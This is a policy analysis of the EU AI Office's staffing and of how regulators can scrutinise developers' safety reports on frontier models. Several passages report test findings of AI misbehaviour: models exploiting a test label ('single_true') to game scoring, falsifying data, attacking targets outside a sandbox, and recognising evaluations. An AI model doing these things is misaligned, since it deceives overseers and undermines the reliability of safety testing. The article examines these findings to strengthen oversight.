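According to Transformer, job postings at the Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars, and a few had packages worth hundreds of millions. A million dollars is more than eight times the Office's highest advertised salary. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but that for AI experts "they don't compete".

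The Office can't match Google's pay, and it doesn't need to. Some people will take a large pay cut for public service, as Möller apparently did, or because they want to be involved when a government decides what to do about a dangerous model. The Office's more relevant competitors are universities and other public institutes. Transformer judged its pay decent by academic standards. But the British institute can pay more than typical civil service jobs, whereas Baneth said that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to raise an offer. Two of the Office's staff left for that institute, which could offer similar work with fewer constraints on pay.

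Recruits from industry bring another complication, because the call makes the posts subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in them, and the person best able to read OpenAI's reports may be someone who used to write them. The Office would have to make sure that this person had no financial stake in the outcome, or give the reports to a colleague who knows the company less well.

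### The empty leadership posts

The Commission set up the AI Office in June 2024 but did not appoint a permanent head of its AI Safety unit until December 2025, when it chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The lead scientific adviser, who guides the Office's testing and evaluation of models, took even longer to find. Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had advertised the job in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, at the end of July 2026, about twenty months after the advertisement opened and two days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect.

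In the meantime, experts drafted the Code of Practice, companies signed it and the duties for new models began to apply. The Office had to decide what to expect of the first Model Reports without a lead scientific adviser and, for some of that time, without a permanent head of the unit. Other people did the work, and some were very good. But a team finds it harder to tell a large company that its tests are inadequate when the official who would normally back that judgment is not in place.

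Petropoulos and Reddel had warned about this after the first hundred days. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, they argued that good scientists want to work for other good scientists, so leaving the top post empty or filling it badly would make every later hire harder. They also feared that the Commission would choose one of its own officials as adviser.

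That fear did not come true, as Abate came from outside, with a doctorate from Berkeley and earlier research posts at Stanford and SRI International, an American research institute. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he specialises in the verification and control of stochastic systems, which behave partly at random. Researchers in verification try to prove that a system will stay within set limits. Testing a language model is messier, because nobody can yet specify what it will do in every situation, and testers have to search for bad behaviour without knowing how much they have missed. Still, someone used to asking what has been proved should be good at spotting a safety argument that rests on a few passed tests.

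Delescluse's background is closer to the one that worried Petropoulos and Reddel, although their complaint was mainly about the adviser. There is a reasonable case for choosing him, because the head of the unit has to persuade senior officials to act on a technical finding, and someone with twenty years in digital policy probably knows how to do that. With Abate beside him, the unit has both kinds of experience, though it would have been much better to have them both in 2024.

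### The British and American institutes

Critics of the AI Office compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer reported that the institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. That 36% technical share is lower than the AI Safety unit's, but the institute had several times as many people if the unit has between 21 and 40. The institute had also grown fast, from over 150 people at the start of 2025, according to the European Business Review.

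Transformer, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million (about $135 million), against €46.5 million ($55 million) for the AI Office. The institute also had more freedom, because its founders deliberately kept it free of much civil service procedure, and it advertises many technical jobs to "nearly all nationalities". Its senior hires include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

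The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Petropoulos and Reddel noted that within a few months of its founding it recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. US federal agencies also mostly hire their own citizens, but this limits them less than it limits the EU, because so many of the world's frontier researchers are American. Federal salaries are a problem too, as Marsh complained in the guest post on the AI Futures blog.

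Neither institute enforces a law like the AI Act, so the British staff can spend their time testing models and publishing research. They don't have to answer complaints, prepare cases that will survive in court or supervise companies that haven't volunteered for it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute made this point to Transformer, but concluded that the EU should have been more ambitious. The difference in duties makes the comparison less damning for the Office's staff, but it makes the Office's funding look worse, because a regulator has more work to do than a research institute and the Office started with less than half the money.

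The Office can demand access to a model even when a company would prefer to refuse, which the British institute cannot do. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld new models suggest that a large team of testers is not much use without this power. The Commission's legal powers are therefore more useful to it than the institute's staff would be, but there is no obvious reason it could not have both.

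### How much reading can forty people do?

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that ten developers each send the Office four reports or updates a year, which makes 40 documents. A lead reader spends five days on each one. Four specialists, one each for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, each spend three days on the tests in their own area. A security expert spends three days on the safeguards. That comes to 20 expert days per document, or 800 a year. At about 200 working days per person after holidays, illness and training, four full-time staff could do the work.

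The unit has work to do besides reading reports. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office*, a page on a careers site, says it also helps to draft legislation, works with other countries and informs EU governments about AI progress and risks. In November 2026 the Office briefed its Advisory Forum and the AI Board, which represents the member states, within three days of each other, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. All this takes time away from reading, though some of it helps with the reports. The briefings covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so somebody at the Office is clearly following the trends.

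If the unit has 24 technical staff who can spend a third of their time on reports, it has 1,600 person-days a year to read them. The table compares this with the time needed for three ways of reading.

| How the staff read a report | Expert days per document | Expert days per year | Share of the time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the developer covered every heading | 3 | 120 | 8% |
| Read closely, with a specialist for each risk | 20 | 800 | 50% |
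| Also question the developer and repeat important tests | 60 | 2,400 | 150% |

On these assumptions, 40 people can read every report carefully, which is more encouraging than the usual complaints about the Office's size suggest. They cannot verify every report, so someone has to choose which ones to spend 60 days verifying, and that choice depends on having read the others well.

The workload in a busy month can also exceed the yearly average, because AI companies watch each other and often release models close together. If six reports arrive at once, the Office needs 120 expert days to finish them. Finishing within three weeks would take all the expert time the unit has in that period (24 people × 15 days × one third).

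Even this assumes that anyone in the unit can assess any part of a report. Suppose that only two people know enough biology to judge the weapons tests, and that each can spend a third of their working hours on them. If the six reports need 18 person-days of their time, the two would finish after 27 working days, or more than five weeks, and all six models would be on sale during that time. If one of them had left for London, the other would need 54 working days, or nearly eleven weeks.

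If a manager has the two biologists drop everything else, they finish in nine working days. But the manager has to know that the biology results are urgent before anyone has read them, perhaps because the developer's summary mentions a new risk tier. It would also help to decide in advance which meetings specialists can miss when several reports arrive together.

If ten of the 40 people hired in 2027 are technical staff for the AI Safety unit and divide their time as their colleagues do, they will add about 670 days of reading and checking reports. The total would then be just under 2,300 days, still less than full verification would take. If those ten only read and check reports, they will add 2,000 days, for a total of 3,600. How the Office uses the new staff could therefore matter more than whether it gets ten or fifteen of them.

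### How many would be enough

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. The units now have about a third of that number, and will have a little over half if the 2027 hiring goes to plan. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, agreed that the Office was "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate".

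The Office's mandate has also grown. The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026, put the Office in charge of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It also added bans, in effect since 2 December, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Most of this work will presumably fall to the compliance unit, but both units draw on the same budget, and a scandal over fake images of real people is likely to bring more complaints than an odd test result.

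In her answer to Müller, Virkkunen defended the Office by citing its headcount, its technical staff, the EU cybersecurity agency's support, and companies' obligation to provide information and access from August. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Office has only a few lawyers reading the reports, but it doesn't answer Voss, because it doesn't estimate how much work the Office expects or how long a report takes to read. The Commission could publish both estimates without revealing anything confidential about a company.

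Whether 200 is the right number depends on what the Office is meant to do. The illustration suggests that reading reports closely takes far fewer people. An office that wanted to repeat the important tests for every new model, keep two or three specialists for each kind of danger and build legal cases at the same time could easily use 200. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked for something closer to this larger office in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November. They wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

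Petropoulos and Reddel wondered whether one organisation should combine innovation, safety and regulation. Splitting the Office now would occupy everyone for a year, just as its powers have come into force. A simpler step would be to give the AI Safety unit its own budget line and a minimum number of technical posts, so that nobody could move the money or posts to another priority without saying so.

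### Pay scales, secondments and faster contracts

A special pay scale for technical staff is the most obvious remedy, and British experience suggests it helps. Doubling the top salary to $240,000 would still leave it far below what a leading company pays, but it would help the Office compete with other governments and ordinary technology firms. However, the staff rules are EU law, so changing them means negotiating with the Parliament and the member states, while other departments argue that their own experts deserve the same pay. This process is unlikely to finish in time to help the Office hire a biologist by March.

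Wider reform may be possible. The Commission is reviewing its whole administration for the first time in more than 25 years and expects final recommendations by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). In October, an outside group advising on the review criticized a culture that punishes failed experiments more than inaction. The group proposed letting two or three departments try AI tools internally without the standard procurement process.

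The AI Office could benefit from using a language model to compare two Model Reports. In minutes, the model could list every test that had changed or disappeared, leaving the specialists to work out why. But many of the best models belong to the companies the Office supervises, and it could not reasonably send Google's unredacted report to a service run by OpenAI. It would need a model that runs on the Commission's own computers, and staff to check for anything it misses.

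Secondments are quicker to arrange than new pay scales. A university or national agency lends the Office an expert for a year or two and usually keeps paying the salary, so the expert doesn't have to give up a career for a one-year contract. This suits rare skills such as biosecurity, where the Office may need someone badly for six weeks and hardly at all for the next six. The drawback is that the Office loses these experts' knowledge when they leave. Experts from AI companies would bring the most relevant experience, but they would be working close to the secrets of their employers' competitors, so the Office should probably borrow only from public bodies and universities.

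A wider exception for hiring non-EU citizens would enlarge the pool of candidates more than any other change. EU rules already let institutions employ them under certain conditions, as the Commission told Kroet. Politics is the larger obstacle. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after protests, including from President Macron of France. Hiring an American to read American companies' secrets for the EU might provoke complaints in both Europe and the United States. It would be easier to defend hiring a Canadian or British specialist in test design for a post that doesn't involve decisions on fines.

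Issuing contracts faster may be the best first step, because much of the delay comes from the order in which the Commission does things. Transformer reported that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission has had the applications for 2027 since September. It could test and interview the strongest technical candidates now and tell them where they stand, so that they can start as soon as funding is available. If the budget allows, it could also promise new hires a second year, provided they pass a trial period.

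## Checking the developer's own test results

Whoever the AI Office hires will mostly read numbers that the developers produced themselves. The developer has the model before anyone else, chooses the tests, decides what score would count as dangerous and writes the conclusion. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, that it ran most of the tests in-house.

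The Code sets only loose limits on a developer's risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, include at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak testing. The developer can also redraw the tiers. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new set of "tracked capability levels" to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025, later updated). A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

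Some of these lines are close to guesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the danger line at 0.60 on a new test of how well a model predicts the effects of changes to a human protein, where 1 is a perfect score. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says the line is difficult to set and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It would be hard to explain to a court why the line should be 0.60 rather than 0.45.

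Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can only practise on public system cards like these two, both from September 2026. An expert reader would first check whether the results reflect the model's full ability, whether the test can still measure progress, and whether the score is closely related to the harm. The reader would then check the human baseline and the margin of error, and finally the conclusion. The order matters because a careful margin of error is no use if the model refused half the questions.

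### Did the model do its best?

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the tester failed to bring the ability out. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and the developer's testers must bring out at least as much ability as people misusing the model could.

OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound on what the model can do. How far Astra's actual ability exceeds that bound depends on details that a hurried reader would skip, such as refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and it got 63% right. That is well below the danger threshold of 80%, which is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. But Astra had refused some questions or given deliberately safe answers that didn't fully address them. When OpenAI counted all of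 those as correct, the score rose to 90%.

Astra answered 38 questions correctly and avoided 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Two of the three scoring methods put the model over the threshold, and the one that keeps it under, at 63%, is the simplest to report. OpenAI published both of its figures and drew the cautious conclusion. A developer could have published only the 63% without lying, and an official who had never run such a test might not know to ask for the other figure.

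A test can also miss a capability if it ends too early. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser with up to 64 helper agents and no expert guidance. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The copy it broke into turned out to lack some of the real product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

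The number of attempts also affects the result. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, set it ten long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A Model Report should give both figures, because the first matters more for an attacker who can try again and the second for a customer who wants a reliable product.

Anthropic found a similar effect in biology. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (fragments of text) to analyse some RNA sequences and design better ones. In a second version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on an older model's attempts. It improved on every measure. Because Anthropic made all three changes at once, we can't tell which of them helped, but the first scores were clearly below the model's limit.

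Testers often avoid refusals by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed the training to refuse harmful requests. This version doesn't always score higher. On OpenAI's protein test it scored 0.35, against 0.40 for the ordinary model, while on a test involving bat coronaviruses it scored 0.45 against 0.42. Anthropic's helpful-only version also sometimes refused or underperformed. The reader should want results from both versions, and the higher score is the safer one to use.

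The Office can easily ask the developer what happened to the score when the testers doubled the time or the number of attempts. If the score was still rising, the developer hasn't found the highest score the model can reach.

### Can the test still measure progress?

ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so researchers would call the test saturated.

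OpenAI also suspected that the score was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different one it had learned in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Good developers should do this, and an official can check for it by comparing the dates the flaws became public with the date the training data ended.

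A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not that it remains below a higher one. Irregular's hardest set of hacking challenges, by contrast, is far from saturated. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven in the top category.

Replacing tests gets harder as models improve. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, a general index of capability and internal measures of the pace of its research. The company redacted many of those measures from the public version of its August risk report. It also said there that it was less confident than before that the risk was low, partly because its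 most concrete tests had saturated.

This may well be the right change, since weeks of watching a model do real work probably reveal more than a test it passes easily. But the Office can't reproduce the impressions of Anthropic's engineers the way it can rerun a test. It should at least ask for the redacted measures.

### Does the score bear on the harm?

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Anthropic tests whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one pathogen out of ten. However, Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may reject some designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test. An official who saw only the one-in-ten result would have little basis for alarm or reassurance.

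OpenAI retired a DNA test for a related reason. Another AI model graded the answers by predicting how each sequence would behave, so the model being tested could raise its score by learning the grading model's mistakes. The newer tests are better because they use unpublished laboratory results, but they still measure the danger only indirectly. One involves viruses that infect only bacteria, which OpenAI says isn't directly relevant to a threat.

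Another of its retired tests shows why officials need transcripts as well as scores. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one was right. Staff found from the transcripts, though they could not have found from the scores, that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

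The scores were also oddly low. The finished Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, against a danger threshold of 30%. Someone who picked one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Unless OpenAI's marking was stricter than its description suggests, the models probably lost marks for some reason other than not knowing the biology, perhaps because they named several candidates. In that case, scores below the threshold would offer almost no reassurance.

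### Compared with whom, and how surely?

Both companies use the same set of virology questions, which specialists wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. Thirty-six virologists who tried the questions averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats that average as the threshold for a notable ability, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among virologists. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Astra 56% before any adjustment for refusals, so both exceed either threshold. But a model that scored 27% would meet Anthropic's threshold and miss OpenAI's, and an official who reads both reports is one of the few people well placed to notice the difference.

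The test has 322 questions, so a score near 58% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, which is enough to reverse a ranking. When Anthropic updated its testing software, the score of its model Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, while that of Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, and they are smaller than the margin of error. The weapons test has only 60 questions, so a score near 63% has a margin of about 12 points either way.

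Human baselines can be even less reliable. For one laboratory troubleshooting test, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, so it depends on the two or three best people who happened to take part. Anthropic's RNA test has a more reliable comparison group of 57 people from the top of the American job market.

Experts who grade a model by hand also disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapons project, from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it 0. An average would hide this disagreement. The third chemist may have used the model badly, or the other two may have been too easily impressed, and the difference matters a lot. The Office could ask to read the three conversations to help judge which explanation is right.

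Inferring actual harm from a test score is probably the least certain step. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. An estimate of this kind given to two decimal places would deserve more suspicion than one labelled as uncertain.

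### Does the conclusion follow?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a tier it calls CB-2, though the evidence is mixed. A model reaches that tier if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant diseases. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. That seems fairly close to the definition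 of CB-2.

The company weighed this against its expert testers' findings. The model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. No expert rated it the equal of a world leader in the field. But Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version the experts had used, so part of the case for "no" may come from poor elicitation. The company admitted that this lowered its confidence, and it gave the model stricter biological safeguards than its weaker models have.

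The conclusion is defensible, and Anthropic was unusually open about its problems. An official should still ask what result would have led the company to conclude that the model had reached the tier. If Anthropic's staff can't describe one, the tier isn't working as a threshold.

In a harder case from the same card, Anthropic tested how well the helpful-only version could run online influence campaigns, and it scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Both objections are sound, but they would apply equally to a score below the tier. A reader should therefore check whether the developer is as quick to doubt reassuring results.

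Sometimes a developer's whole safety argument depends on a model having reached one threshold but not a higher one. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, that model reached the company's "alert threshold" for hacking but not its critical level. The reader needs to know what evidence separates the two levels and how far the model was from the critical one.

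### What five samples can show

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n random samples include at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This formula gives the earlier figure of 23% for five samples and a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, the Office needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) samples, which is 59 for a behaviour in 5% of runs and 299 for one in 1%.

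Two outside tests of Astra give real rates to test this on. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking tests in which somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident, and counted how often Astra attacked targets outside the test. It then repeated the tests with instructions that more clearly ruled out using the internet. OpenAI published all the results.

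| Behaviour | Share of runs | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol falsifies data | 36 of 100 | 89% | 7 |
| Astra attacks outside targets | 60 of 499 | 47% | 24 |
| Invented example | 5% | 23% | 59 |
| Invented example | 1% | 5% | 299 |
| Astra attacks outside targets despite clearer instructions | 2 of 500 | 2% | 748 |
| Astra falsifies data | 17 of 10,000 | 0.8% | 1,761 |

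An official who read five samples would very probably have caught the older model falsifying data, but would almost certainly have missed Astra doing so. By the same formula, if an official sees nothing wrong in five samples, the behaviour could still occur in as many as 45% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The Office can ask for more samples, so the limit is reading time. At ten minutes each, 59 transcripts take about ten hours, 299 take about fifty, and 1,761 would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. Transcripts of long agent tasks take longer. It makes sense to ask for large sets only where a rare failure would be serious, such as an attack on outside systems, and to have software pick out suspicious transcripts first.

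The calculations depend on the samples being random and the reader recognising the behaviour. The developer draws the samples, but the Office could instead ask for a numbered list of all the runs and choose the sample itself. This would take a few minutes and remove one reason for doubt.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In Apollo's six test environments, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28% of samples at the high setting. Apollo therefore warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how well it would behave elsewhere.

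OpenAI tried to get round the problem by building a test from ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, replayed each up to a certain point and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. A stated suspicion of being tested appeared in 9.6% of Astra's tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had stated this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

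That is a good check, and the Office could ask any developer to repeat it. It makes it unlikely that the suspicions the model wrote down about being tested explain the improvement, but it can't rule out that the model sometimes recognises a test without writing that it has.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the British institute's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. It attacked outside targets 60 times in 499 runs, which would overstate the danger if it did so only because it knew the targets weren't real. The institute couldn't yet tell whether that was the reason and was running further experiments. Until that is known, a reader should give less weight to any rate of good or bad behaviour from a test that the model often recognised.

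### The rule on outside testers

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. It exempts "similarly safe or safer" models and signatories that searched for evaluators without success. A signatory whose search failed must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That should make release harder to justify, though the Code doesn't specify by how much.

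A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to keep commercial secrets if the work involves them. "Independent" means having no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer. The definition includes no threshold for when income from one company counts as dependence, which matters because the field has only a handful of testers and customers.

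The developer must give outside testers adequate access, information and time, by the same standards that apply to its own staff. Their access can include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, and the 20-business-day guideline also applies to their tests. Measure 3.5 also calls for the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

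In practice, testing is more hurried. Apollo tested Astra for three days, and for two of them it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Three days is far less than the Code's 20 business days, although that figure also covers designing the tests and analysing the results, which Apollo may have done outside its three days. The British institute said that limited time had reduced the depth of part of its work, and it couldn't complete some of the tests.

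SecureBio seems to have had better access. OpenAI gave it versions of Astra with and without refusal training, and switched off the filters that customers face. Anthropic also brought in outside testers, including METR, and says their input counted in its decision to release. Two system cards are too few to establish how common this is among the 21 signatories. Both companies publish more than most, so their practice is probably better than average.

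### How far to trust the developer

The best argument for relying on developers is that they can run tests nobody else can. OpenAI measures whether its models can find 41 real bugs from its own research that took experienced staff hours or days to solve. No outsider could have written that test. Developers also have the computing power and know how the model was trained. Since August, they have risked a fine if they don't assess the model's risks properly.

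Developers sometimes report conclusions that go against their financial interest, and these deserve more trust than conclusions that save them money. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its framework, and had to strengthen its safeguards as a result. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents.

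Most conclusions favor the developer, however, and a developer under pressure to release doesn't need to falsify anything to reach one. Suppose that a model's true ability lies exactly on a threshold, so that each run of a test is equally likely to score above or below it. A developer that ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score would report a result below the threshold seven times out of eight. The developer also judges which results are relevant enough to report. Results can arrive late, too. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the public model card it had promised. A spokesperson said that the company had done the tests and that the card was "forthcoming".

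Honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberate misreporting. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release because somebody had set up the tests incorrectly. Those scores had little to do with systemic risk, but a similar mistake could affect scores that do.

Compulsory outside testing is the usual remedy, and the Astra card has evidence for and against it. In some very hard hacking problems, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task, and Astra never attacked it. The British institute used a different set-up and recorded attacks on outside targets in 12% of runs. The best argument for outside testers is that they think of different tests, since an official who had only OpenAI's test would have seen a perfect score.

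OpenAI found more evidence of Astra's raw hacking ability than the outside tester, Irregular, did. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's staff saw Astra break into the official release of a major browser after 41 hours. An official who trusted only Irregular's results would have underestimated the model. Outside testing is therefore worth requiring in addition to the developer's own tests, but a well-qualified firm that visits for three days could easily write a reassuring report about a dangerous model.

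The Code already requires most of what a mandate would, so it would help more to close the gaps in how developers carry it out. For any model near a risk tier, the Office could treat 20 business days as the normal minimum for outside testing, expect the outside testers to choose at least some of the tests, and be slow to accept a developer's claim that it searched for a qualified tester and found none. This would delay some releases, and there may not be enough qualified testers if several companies finish models in the same month, so it makes sense to start with the most serious risks.

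The developer also chooses the outside evaluator, who may hope for more work. The Code lets developers arrange for outside evaluators to tell the Office directly what access and resources they had. The Office should ask for this every time, because an evaluator who wanted twenty days and got three is more likely to say so in a letter the developer hasn't edited.

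## Telling an alarming trend from a routine report

An official who trusts every test in a Model Report may still not know whether to worry. In the earlier example, a jump from 15% to 55% on hard hacking tasks was alarming, but 55% would be unremarkable if the previous model had scored 53%. The official therefore needs an earlier score from the same test, run the same way, which developers often don't have.

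Trends are hard to see in safety reports partly because developers drop tests once models get nearly everything right, as Anthropic did with its older tests of AI research ability. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that an Anthropic system card described all of the company's tests in this area as close to saturation. Dropping such tests is sensible, but it ends the series of scores just when the models have become good enough for the series to matter. The replacement test starts with a single score, which isn't enough to show a trend.

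Scores can also rise because the testers allowed more time or supplied better tools. Suppose a developer's old model solved 30% of a set of tasks when given one hour per task, and its new model solves 50% when given eight. If the old model would have solved 45% in eight hours, most of the gain came from the extra time. An official who saw only the 30% and the 50% would credit the new model with the whole gain. They would miss that the old model has been on sale for months and could already solve 45% for anyone willing to pay for eight hours per task.

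Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI and Google both use the word "critical" for a level of hacking ability, but each wrote its own definition. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold depends on how much faster the company's models are improving, while OpenAI publishes the share of research tasks that its agents finish. Both measures are reasonable, but an official can't tell from them which company is closer to a dangerous level of capability.

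### A record, an expected rate and a rule

The Office mostly needs good record-keeping. It would choose a few measures it can compare across models and companies, and file each score with the test version, the date, and the tools and time allowed. It would use these scores to work out how fast models usually improve. Before the next report arrives, it would write down how far above that rate a result must be for someone to call the developer.

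Anthropic's figures show how this could work. The company tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Its next leading model, Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead, a difference Anthropic considered within the margin of error.

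If the Office had decided in advance to question developers about any model more than 3 points above the line, it would have questioned Anthropic about Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.7. The same rule would take longer to detect a lasting change of pace. If the pace of progress suddenly doubled, the gap between new models and the line would grow by a little over 1 point a month and exceed 3 points in less than three months. But the Office sees a score only when a report arrives, so with one release every three months it might take nearly six months to notice.

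The Office also has to keep the trend line fixed. If officials refit it after every report, each model that advances faster than expected will raise the expected rate, and the next such model will look normal.

Setting the rule beforehand matters because people can reasonably fit the same scores in several ways. When METR published a chart of Anthropic's scores in November 2026, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it without trend lines, then with public models only, then with only the largest models. One version showed a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. It fitted quite well, though METR had drawn a change of slope with no jump. An official who picks the line after seeing the scores could justify alarm or calm from the same chart, and would be under some pressure to choose calm.

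### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure for such a record is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR reports h. A model with an h of 12 hours doesn't work for 12 hours. It has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person that long, perhaps in a few minutes. If b is 1, it has an 80% chance only on tasks a quarter as long, which here means three hours.

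This helps a regulator because people who have never heard of the test can understand the unit, and because METR can add longer tasks as models improve, so the scale has no ceiling. In practice, METR has struggled to add them fast enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that the set of tasks was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated task length of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimate of about 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

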